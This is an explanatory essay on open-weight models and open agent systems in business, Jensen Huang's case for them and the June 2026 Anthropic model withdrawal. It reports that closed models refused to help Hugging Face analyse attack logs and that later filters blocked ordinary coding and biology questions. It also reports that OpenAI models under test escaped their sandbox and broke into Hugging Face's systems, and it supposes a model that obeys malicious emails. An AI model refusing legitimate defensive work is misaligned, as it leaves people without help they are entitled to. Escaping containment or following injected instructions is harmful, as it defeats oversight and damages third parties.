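# Open-weight models and open agent systems in companies: the arguments for and against

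## Open weights, open agent software and closed services

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can send an email, run code or place an order as well as write text. A company can rent an agent from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or assemble one by downloading an open-weight model and free software that connects it to the company's systems. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer or with hosts that the developer chooses, and customers use the model as a service.

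Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that every company needs an open agent system. Critics answer that nobody can recall weights once they are public, that users can remove a model's safeguards, and that an agent with access to company systems is hard to secure. Both sides use "open" loosely. It can describe a model, a program or a whole agent, and a company can use an open version of one and closed versions of the others.

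### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model instructions, memory and a list of available tools, then carries out any tool call in the model's answer and returns the result, repeating this until the task is finished. The runtime is the environment where the agent runs, and it enforces limits on files, network access and credentials. The tools are what the agent acts on, such as a mail account, a browser or an ordering system.

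OpenClaw, the best-known open harness, shows how separate these parts are. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version as Warelay in November 2025, and after several name changes it became OpenClaw in January 2026. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, and uses "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. The MIT License lets anyone use, change and resell its code. OpenClaw contains no model, so the user connects one, which may be an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or a closed one such as Anthropic's Claude. A company that runs OpenClaw may therefore still send every prompt to a closed provider.

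OpenClaw collected 250,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in fewer than four months, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger. Android Authority's *Used Moltbot?* (2026) reported that the project would stay open source under an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. A leading developer of closed models therefore now backs the leading open harness.

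The runtime can come from yet another supplier. In March 2026 Nvidia launched NemoClaw, a package that adds Nvidia's open Nemotron models and a runtime called OpenShell to OpenClaw. Quartz's *Nvidia wants in on the OpenClaw craze* (2026) described how a company can use it to run an open model on its own machine or send queries to a closed model in the cloud through what Nvidia calls a privacy router. The harness and the runtime stay the same either way. Tools are usually the least open part. In most firms, even an agent built entirely from downloadable software will place its orders through a commercial accounting package.

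### Open weights and open source

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anybody use it for any purpose. Published weights are closer to a compiled program. A company can run them, keep them and alter them by further training (fine-tuning), but it cannot learn from them what data the developer used or how the model was trained. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for a data recipe. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes one.

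Most people who argued about open models in the second half of 2026 had Kimi K3 in mind. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released it on 16 July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's own services. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. They became available that day as a 1.56-terabyte download.

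A clause in the K3 licence, quoted by Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires some firms to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially. It applies to firms that sell access to models as a service and whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds 20 million dollars over any twelve months. Moonshot therefore calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", a distinction missing from the Beijing government's headline. The clause does not appear to cover a manufacturer that runs K3 for its own staff, but it does affect the firms from which that manufacturer might rent the model.

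Some models are fully open. In November 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), along with their final weights, 380 intermediate checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. For the later stages of training, the institute supplies programs that regenerate the data. The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause like Moonshot's. An outside laboratory with enough computing power could rebuild these models or check what data they were trained on, but it can't do either with K3. Weights and a usable licence are enough for a company that only wants to run an agent and adjust it. The missing data matters when someone needs to explain why the model behaves as it does.

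### One purchasing agent in four arrangements

Suppose a pump manufacturer wants an agent to handle routine purchasing. The agent reads requests from the workshop, asks suppliers for quotes by email, compares the replies and places orders of up to $5,000. Anything larger goes to a human buyer. The job and the tools stay the same throughout, but who runs the model and the harness varies.

The simplest option is to rent everything. The provider runs a closed model inside its own harness, and the pump maker writes the instructions and grants access to its mailbox and ordering system. Setting this up takes little technical skill. The company sees the activity records the provider chooses to display, and the provider decides when to replace the model with a new version.

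In the next arrangement, the company installs OpenClaw on its own server and connects it to the same closed model. The company now controls the harness, so it can record each tool call, rewrite the code that enforces the $5,000 limit, and switch to another developer's model by changing a setting and retesting. The company still sends supplier quotes to the model's provider because the model has to read them, and the contract determines what the provider may keep.

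The pump maker could instead keep OpenClaw and connect it to a hosted open model, an open-weight model that another firm runs and sells as a service. Willison noted that when the K3 weights came out, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to model hosts, already listed seven hosts for K3. The host the company picks receives the quotes, and Moonshot doesn't see them unless it is that host. If the host drops K3 or raises its price, the company can buy the same model from another host.

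Finally, the company can download the weights and run both the model and the harness on hardware that it administers. The model can then process quotes without their leaving the company's systems. The obstacle is the amount of hardware K3 needs. Its weights alone would fill more than eleven Nvidia H200s, a common data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, and processing emails takes additional memory. A firm of this size would probably rent the machines or choose a smaller model.

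| | Closed model as a service | Closed model in an open harness | Hosted open model in an open harness | Self-hosted open model in an open harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can read its logs?** | The provider; the company sees what the provider displays | The company reads all harness logs; the provider can read prompts and answers | The company reads all harness logs; the host can read prompts and answers | The company |
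| **Who can change its behaviour?** | The company, through instructions and settings; the provider, in every other respect | The company, through instructions, harness code and tools; the provider, through the model and its safeguards | The company, as in the column to the left, and by fine-tuning if the host will run the result; the host, through its filters and choice of version | The company, including the weights and the safeguards |
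| **Who can update it?** | The provider | The company updates the harness, the provider the model | The company updates the harness; the host decides which model version it serves | The company |
| **Who can withdraw the model?** | The provider, or a government acting through it | The provider, or a government acting through it; the company can connect another model | The host, though other hosts may still offer the same weights | Nobody can remove the company's copy from a distance; a law or licence can forbid its use |
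| **Who can stop the agent?** | The company and the provider | The company, and the provider by refusing requests | The company, and the host by refusing requests | The company |

The bottom row varies less than the debate suggests. In all four arrangements, the pump maker can halt the agent's purchasing by revoking its password to the ordering system, without access to the weights. Self-hosting removes the outside party that could also stop the agent. Whether the firm should welcome this depends on whether it has someone on duty who would notice if the agent began ordering far too many parts.

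Holding a model's weights matters most for controlling updates. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which tests AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares a closed model with an open-weight one partly because a user can keep one version of an open model and rerun it indefinitely, while a hosted commercial version can change over time. However, the study accessed its open model through a hosted service too. A company that tests a purchasing agent in March can count on it using the same model in September only if the company runs the weights itself or trusts its host not to change them.

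### Three meanings of control

The table mostly covers the control a company has over its own agent. Huang described this kind of control in July 2026, when an interviewer asked him whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models. "You download the models, you can fine-tune it," he said, adding that users can put guardrails on it as they wish (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*). This accurately describes the table's right-hand column, provided the company has engineers who can do the work.

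For developers, control means what they can still do about a model after its release. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who misuses Claude, and it can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Moonshot can publish a better version of K3, but the copies people have already downloaded will not change, and its only remaining control over how people use them is the licence. Giving up control had a practical benefit for Moonshot. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Once the weights were released, other firms could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away.

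Governments also have control over developers and users. In June 2026 the United States government restricted the export of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on security grounds. Anthropic's customers regained access after the company added a filter that blocks searches for software vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware. The government could do this because a single firm held the weights and had to obey American law. No such firm controls access to K3. A government can forbid companies on its territory to use the model, or put pressure on the hosts there, but a pump maker abroad with its own copy would keep using it as before.

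These kinds of control can conflict. When the pump maker brings K3 in-house, it gains control over its agent, but Moonshot and the authorities lose some of theirs. So even if open models do give companies control, that may not answer a regulator's objection. Conversely, a government's power to switch off a closed model gives it oversight but puts the customer at risk of interruption.

### How capable open models are in late 2026

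Until recently, most open models could not do the work companies needed. Evan Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM 5.3, the latter from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

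When Moonshot released K3, the model was close to the best closed models, though Moonshot acknowledged that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents, and above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on another test of professional work. On 23 October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training after the initial stage, and it released the weights on 4 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), no open-weight model had placed so high before.

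The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that companies can run it on their own infrastructure, though it is optimised for Amazon's chips. Ergo scored 65.4% on a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 4.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Nvidia model's successor, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027, according to Nvidia.

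*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open models trail the closed frontier. Raschka takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached it. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. The lag grows between releases, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. On their release days, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and K3 95, so the gap seems to widen and narrow rather than steadily shrink. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing models, including private ones, is probably longer.

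The gap also depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch's newsletter published the finding on the day Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so the comparison presumably excludes that model. The widest differences are in the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

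| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE: coding, public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science: scientific computing, public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE: software engineering, Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon: very long tasks, Amazon's private tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

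On the public coding test, the best open model is slightly ahead of all three closed ones, but on Amazon's very long tasks, Fable 5.2 solves more than three times as many as either open model. Developers may tune their models to public tests, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because Terminal-Bench Science is also public and shows a gap almost as striking. Difficulty and length also seem to matter. Amazon's ranking of Ergo above Kimi on its own private tasks deserves some suspicion. Its finding that closed models beat Ergo is easier to believe, although Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic.

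A purchasing agent's work is at the easier end of this range, since reading five quotes and filling in an order takes minutes. On GDPval-AA, a public test of professional work, Amazon reports a score of 89.0 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 90.8 for Opus 5.5. The pump maker may lose more performance because of its hardware. In September 2026, when the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top and the best that fits on one chip twenty-three points below. A firm that wants to run its agent on a single machine in its own building has to choose from those smaller models, and the 93-day lag does not apply to them.

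## Nvidia's argument that every company needs an open agent system

Between March and December 2026, Jensen Huang argued for open agents in a keynote, interviews and testimony to Congress, and Nvidia signed an open letter on the subject. His claim changed over those months. In March he told companies they needed a plan for a free agent harness. By July he was defending open-weight models against possible restrictions, and in December he asked that Americans be able to use open models as well as closed ones.

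### From OpenClaw to open models

Huang gave the first version of this argument on 16 March at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose. In the keynote, as recorded in Nvidia's *Transcript* (Huang, 2026), he likened OpenClaw to an operating system because it manages files and tools, schedules jobs, splits a request into steps and starts further agents to carry them out. He said that companies had once needed a strategy for Linux, the free operating system that now runs most servers, and later for HTML, the format of web pages, and Kubernetes, free software for running programs across many machines, and that every company now needed a strategy for agents.

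The telecoms trade site Fierce Network quoted Jensen Huang's question to chief executives as "What's your OpenClaw strategy?" Dastin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligencer-Jensen Huang wants every company to have an OpenClaw plan*, understood him the same way. Nvidia's transcript has "open source strategy" instead, but it also renders OpenClaw as "open cloud" and "open clause", so the reporters are probably right. If so, a company can follow the March advice by running OpenClaw with Claude, without using an open-weight model.

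Huang said the one catch was that an agent inside a corporate network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, a combination he said no company could allow unchecked. He presented NemoClaw as the solution. Its runtime can enforce the rules in a company's policy engine, the software that already controls what each employee may do. He said this made OpenClaw "enterprise ready". He also said companies would want custom models for their agents, and offered Nvidia's Nemotron family as the starting point.

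In July Huang turned from harnesses to models. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings* (Liang, 2026) reported a conversation in which he credited the progress of agents to better models, open ecosystems and stronger engineering of safeguards. Five days later, in an interview published as Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, he answered questions about whether Washington should keep Chinese models out. He said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them, and he denied that downloaded models give Beijing a backdoor. He argued that openness makes AI more secure because outside researchers can examine a model, expose its weaknesses and build defences, whereas a world with one model would have "one single point of attack, one single source of failure".

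Huang applied part of this reasoning to a closed model too. Anthropic was then limiting access to Claude Mythos, its model with strong cyber capabilities, and Huang wanted the company to sell it to everyone as a service. He said developers should harden powerful models by testing them and fixing faults quickly, rather than restrict access from the outset. His position in July was therefore that capable AI should be widely available, whether its weights were open or closed.

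Huang said in London on 14 October that British companies and government agencies could not depend on "opaque" models from OpenAI or Anthropic for mission-critical work, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (Ingham, 2026). He said an organisation might be unable to outsource such work for reasons of trust, regulation, sovereignty, control or proprietary knowledge. He called an opaque service "fine, frankly" for everything else.

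Huang's December remarks were milder. On 1 December he told a closed House hearing that the freedom to build AI should belong to all Americans and not to a few companies, according to 刘 (2026), in *黄仁勋呼吁支持发展开源人工智能模型*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He said Americans should be able to use both open and closed models, provided the models are rigorously evaluated, have suitable safeguards and comply with the law and national security requirements. At a panel the next day he called open models "the ultimate democracy of technology" and advised companies to give agents only minimum permissions (EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026)). His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December lists open models as the third of three principles and discusses them in two sentences (Huang's *Statement of Jensen Huang*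 (2026)). The hearing concerned export controls, so the brevity proves little, but the testimony does not include the claim that every company needs an open system.

### The open letter of 24 July

The fullest written version of the case is an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared eight days after K3 and was posted by both NVIDIA (2026) and Microsoft (2026). Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which interprets it as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limit on open weights. Huang shared the letter in his first post on the social network X.

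The signatories argue that open weights widen access, because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced open model without training one from scratch. These organisations can also use a small, cheap model for routine work and save the largest models for hard problems. The signatories also argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and among firms that sell cloud computing, chips and applications. Finally, they say customers gain control, because they can decide where their data goes, adapt a model to their needs, avoid dependence on one provider and keep what they have learned if they move elsewhere.

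The letter's signatories concede that releasing weights carries safety risks, because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. This doesn't show that the defenders' models must be open, since a defender could in principle rent a closed model of the same strength.

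An incident that same month partly fills that gap. OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so its staff turned to open models that they could run themselves, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. One case doesn't show how often this happens. A closed provider could fix the problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access, but Hugging Face needed help that week. Attackers can also download open models, and the signatories do not try to work out whether attackers or defenders gain more.

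They ask four things of policymakers:

- to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad;
- to leave distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, legal as a technique, and to deal with unlawful copying from closed models through targeted laws and contracts.

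The last request was the only part of the letter that surprised Willison. It was well timed, because on the day of Huang's July interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was examining Chinese models for stolen American intellectual property and might impose sanctions.

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. Google and OpenAI joined within days. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and OpenClaw. Anthropic did not sign and published a separate position, in which it said that it had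 never advocated a ban. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models had caused the alarm, have not signed the letter either, which is about American leadership.

Signing required little of these firms. All the requests in the text are addressed to government, and signatories do not commit to releasing a model. OpenAI could sign despite having accused Chinese rivals of copying capabilities from its models, and could go on selling mostly closed models. The list of signatories therefore shows how many companies oppose restrictions on open weights, but it is much weaker evidence that they believe every company should run an open agent.

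On 27 July Nvidia followed with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants officials to treat open models as defensive assets. The alliance warned in its founding statement that blanket restrictions would concentrate power and vulnerability in a few closed providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Huang made the same case to senators in Washington a day later. Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said after their meeting that he doubted anyone could put the genie "back in the bottle".

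### The argument in five premises

Huang's statements can be assembled into an argument with five premises and the conclusion that every company needs an open agent system. He has never laid it out formally himself, and each premise needs more support than he has given.

| Premise | Where Huang states it | What the conclusion also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents are becoming a general computing platform. | March: the agent is "the new computer" | Each company must run agents of its own, and can't simply buy software with agents in it |
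| 2. A company must adapt and own what it builds on that platform. | March, on custom models; October, on mission-critical work | The same must hold for routine work |
| 3. Only open components allow this. | October, for mission-critical work | No contract with a closed provider, and no open harness around a closed model, would do as well |
| 4. Engineers can solve the security problems. | March, on NemoClaw; July, on testing and fixing | The risk that remains must be smaller than the benefit, even for a firm with few security staff |
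| 5. Many models are safer than a few. | July | Open release must lead to many independent models in actual use |

One of Huang's predictions in the March keynote poses a problem for the first premise. He predicted that every company that sells software as a service would become an "agentic-as-a-service company", renting out specialised agents. If he is right, the pump manufacturer may get its purchasing agent from the firm that already supplies its accounting software. It would then use the new platform every day without having its own system, open or closed, which is roughly how most companies use databases now.

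The second premise's claim about ownership is easier to defend for some companies than for others. On 1 December Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for open models, told an audience in Washington that companies must ask who owns the intelligence behind their software. *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命* (杨, 2026) reports her example of CodeRabbit, which fine-tuned a Nemotron model for 100 dollars. That price presumably leaves out the staff who prepared the data and checked the result. CodeRabbit, which builds AI tools for programmers, already employs such people, but the pump maker does not.

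Much of what a company builds around an agent is also stored outside the model's weights. Suppose the pump maker's buyers spend a year correcting their agent and writing down which suppliers deliver late, which parts have substitutes and when to ask a human. If they keep these notes as instruction files in OpenClaw, along with the logs and a set of test orders, the company owns all of it and can use it with another model, open or closed. Only the lessons it adds to a model by fine-tuning depend on access to the weights. The third premise is therefore too strong, because an open harness protects much of the company's investment even when the weights are closed.

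Huang supports the fourth premise mainly with Nvidia's own product. He has reason to think engineering helps, because a runtime can block an agent from the payroll files whatever the model outputs. But in the keynote he described a combination of powers that no company could allow, then called the repaired version "safe and secure" without offering any test results.

If society is safer with many models, as the last premise holds, a government has a reason not to restrict them. The premise gives the pump maker little reason to buy an open system, because one company's choice of model makes almost no difference to society's safety. Huang is therefore making separate arguments about what a company should buy and what a legislature should permit, and a reader can accept either without the other.

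### Weights and source code

The keynote and the letter both rely heavily on the comparison with Linux, but the historical examples are more mixed than Huang suggests. Linux and Kubernetes are programs with public source code. HTML is a published standard, which companies adopted by writing their pages in that format. Huang also compared OpenClaw to Windows, which is a closed product. Windows was the main operating system of the personal-computer age he was describing, so a general platform can evidently succeed without being open.

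His claim that OpenClaw did more in weeks than Linux did in thirty years also needs care, because it appears to rest on GitHub stars. Linux's developers do most of their work by email and on other sites, and the number of machines that run Linux is a better measure of its success.

The comparison fits the harness well. If the pump maker wants to know what stops its agent from placing an order above $5,000, a programmer can open the code, find the line that compares the order with the limit, and check that no tool call can bypass it. Another programmer can repeat the check. Either can fix a mistake and send the correction to the project's maintainers, who can pass it on to every other user.

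Weights cannot be read like code. No single number in K3 is the spending rule or a tendency to believe a supplier's email. To find out what the model does when a supplier asks for $5,001, the company has to run it many times, with different wordings, and look at the answers. When the signatories write that anyone can "inspect" an open-weight model, they mostly mean this kind of testing, and a customer can do some of it on a closed model too. With the weights, a researcher can also measure the model's internal activity and alter the model to see what changes, without the developer's permission. This is a real advantage, but it reveals much less than reading code does. The letter's lesson from open-source software, that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, applies almost fully to the harness and runtime but only partly to the weights.

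The comparison works better for copying and sharing. Fierce Network reported that Huang told a press session after the keynote that any company could branch from OpenClaw and build on its own version. This is called forking, and it can be done with model weights too. If the licence allows, a hospital group can fine-tune an open model on medical records and publish the result for other hospitals.

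Changes made to separate copies of a model are harder to combine than changes to Linux. The maintainers of Linux can combine a security fix from one company with a speed improvement from another, so small contributions have added up over thirty years. If one firm trains a fault out of K3 and another trains K3 to read engineering drawings, neither can simply add the other's change to its own copy. Researchers can average the weights of the two models, but the results are hard to predict. It is usually better to share the training data and method and train again. Nvidia makes this easier by publishing datasets and training recipes along with its Nemotron weights, so in this respect its models are closer to Linux than K3 is.

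The history of Linux also suggests a more modest reading of Huang's advice. Few companies have changed Linux's code. Most rent it from a cloud provider or pay a distributor such as Red Hat to maintain it. They benefit from its openness indirectly, because they can switch to another supplier of nearly the same product if theirs raises prices too far. If agents follow the same pattern, most companies will buy a hosted open model in a supported package. They would have the kind of strategy Huang recommends without doing much of the adapting and owning in his second premise.

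### Single points of failure

"Failure" covers several events in this argument, and openness helps with some more than others. The simplest is an interruption. When a provider has an outage or withdraws a model, as Anthropic had to do in June, all its customers lose the model at once. The signatories are right that openness helps here, because several firms host K3 and a company with its own copy doesn't depend on any of them.

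A fault in the model itself, however, can expose every company that uses it. Suppose 100 companies divide equally among four closed models, and one of the models obeys a certain kind of malicious email. That weakness exposes 25 companies. If a free model then appears that is nearly as good and much cheaper, and 80 of the 100 build their agents on it, the same weakness in that model exposes 80, even though their systems have different owners, hosts and settings. Fine-tuning may remove the weakness from some of the copies, but a company that trains its copy to compare quotes for pump parts has no particular reason to expect that.

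When many organizations use the same open-source component, one bug can expose them all. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a free program that a large part of the web used to encrypt its traffic. The bug had been in the publicly available code for two years. OpenSSL was a sensible choice for each website, but because so many used it, hundreds of thousands were vulnerable at the same time. Openness helped with the repair, since anyone could examine and apply it, but each operator had to do so separately, and some took a long time.

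The safety benefit of having many models depends on how many independently trained models companies use, which the letter does not estimate. Open weights could raise or lower that number. They let new developers learn from existing models and enter the market at lower cost, but they also encourage everyone to build on whichever free model is currently best and give companies less reason to train their own.

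Nvidia's own projects show both tendencies. In March it founded the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral, the search firm Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab. The coalition's first project, Fierce Network reported, was a single base model for the next Nemotron family. Specialists can adapt it to many industries, but every version will inherit something from that base. Ten firms, including CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow, have also adopted Nvidia's runtime, OpenShell, according to a company press release (NVIDIA, 2026). A flaw in OpenShell could reach agents in all of them, whichever models they use. OpenShell is open software, which should help people find such flaws, but it is also a common component, as OpenSSL was.

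Huang argues that dependence on a few suppliers makes the world more vulnerable, but he does not apply this argument to hardware. The first principle in his Senate testimony is that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology, which in practice largely means Nvidia's. He may have good strategic reasons for wanting that, but it is in tension with his argument about suppliers.

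### What each side stands to gain

Huang has openly acknowledged Nvidia's interest, telling Axios in July that "Free AI should be great for chips." If the model costs nothing, a customer can spend more of its budget on the machines that run it, and cheaper AI should bring in customers who could not afford it before. Self-hosting may help Nvidia further, because the same work probably needs more chips when it is spread over many small owners. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy day and night, while a small company's own machine sits idle after working hours.

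Nvidia makes the connection openly in its marketing. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, presents the company's desktop machines as the way to run open models "safely and economically", and says customers can now link eight of them to run larger models. Nvidia also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Ingham notes that OpenAI and Google are designing their own chips. A market dominated by closed developers might therefore one day depend less on Nvidia.

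Investors sold Nvidia shares after K3 appeared because they thought cheaper, more efficient models would reduce the need for data centres. Huang thinks they misread K3, as he says they misread DeepSeek in 2025. If the investors are right, the technology Huang has promoted this year hurts Nvidia.

The closed developers have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public when Axios examined the dispute. Good free alternatives push their prices down. The Next Web described the three firms missing from the first list of signatories as the ones that would gain most from a crackdown. But restrictions could also hurt them by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption. Two of the three later signed. Amazon has interests on several sides because it sells computing, designs chips,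 has released an open-weight model and has a large investment in Anthropic.

These interests don't show whether a premise is true, but they are a reason to check it. A customer with a tank and a clock can test whether a pump moves 200 litres a minute, even though the sales staff who say so earn a commission. Interests matter most where the listener has to take the speaker's word, as with Huang's assurance that NemoClaw is safe for a company to use, and least where both sides can examine the evidence. Released weights cannot be recalled, whether or not Anthropic profits from people believing it, and the letter's signatories conceded this although they had good reason to leave it out.

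Speakers' interests also affect what they leave out. Huang says little in his keynote about companies for which a rented agent would be enough, and companies that rent out agents will seldom mention that they might withdraw them.

Huang has not argued that companies should give up closed models. "The world needs both closed and open models," Nvidia wrote when it launched its alliance, and in July Huang expected many users to keep paying for the convenience, reliability and stronger performance of closed services. Taken with his remarks in London, this amounts to a narrower and better claim than the one in the keynote: a company needs open components for work that it cannot let an outsider see, change or switch off. By that test, the pump maker can probably rent its purchasing agent, since a human buyer could take over for a week if the service stopped. An agent that worked on its unpublished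 pump designs or helped run the production line would be harder to entrust to an outsider.

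## Control over cost, data and continued access

Huang's second and third premises imply that a company with open weights no longer depends on the firm that trained its model. Whether that is true varies with what the company wants to protect. A hosted open model is enough for some purposes, while others require the company to run the model itself. Closed models also offer much of the saving on price.

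### The June 2026 withdrawal

The strongest recent evidence for Huang's argument is a US government order that led Anthropic to shut off two of its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers then used the model to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, presumably because it had no quick way to check users' nationalities. The company disputed the order, arguing that the software flaws Fable 5 had found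 were minor and that other public models could find them too.

American and foreign customers therefore both lost the models. Companies that had bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too, because all three were reselling Anthropic's model. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working.

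On 26 June the government restored selected government organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to customers the next day. The restored model was slightly different because Anthropic had agreed to block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the filters now also caught ordinary coding work and basic biology.

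Most customers could go back to an older Claude model for those nineteen days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few companies can have built anything that depended on it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and then recovered, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*.

Spending data from Ramp, which processes card and invoice payments for American businesses, shows little sign of a mass move to open models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. Ramp estimates the use of open models from payments to platforms that offer many models, both open and closed. The share of AI-buying businesses using these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, and to 6.4% in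 August according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. It grew by about 0.3 points a month both before and after the withdrawal. In June, 93.2% of the businesses on these platforms also paid Anthropic.

American firms had the least to fear from an order aimed at foreigners, so Ramp's figures may understate the reaction elsewhere. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken an American cut-off seriously as a possibility until that weekend (Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*). Shares in Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, rose by more than 30% the following Monday, when it released a new open model. But Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, another American developer of closed models, for help with cyber defence (Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves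 the door open for open-source AI*). By late August, investors and analysts thought that political risk mattered less to customers than price and performance, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of a Financial Times report.

The risk remains. In October, the government had still not published its framework for reviewing new models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so customers cannot predict which release might be next.

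### Continued access

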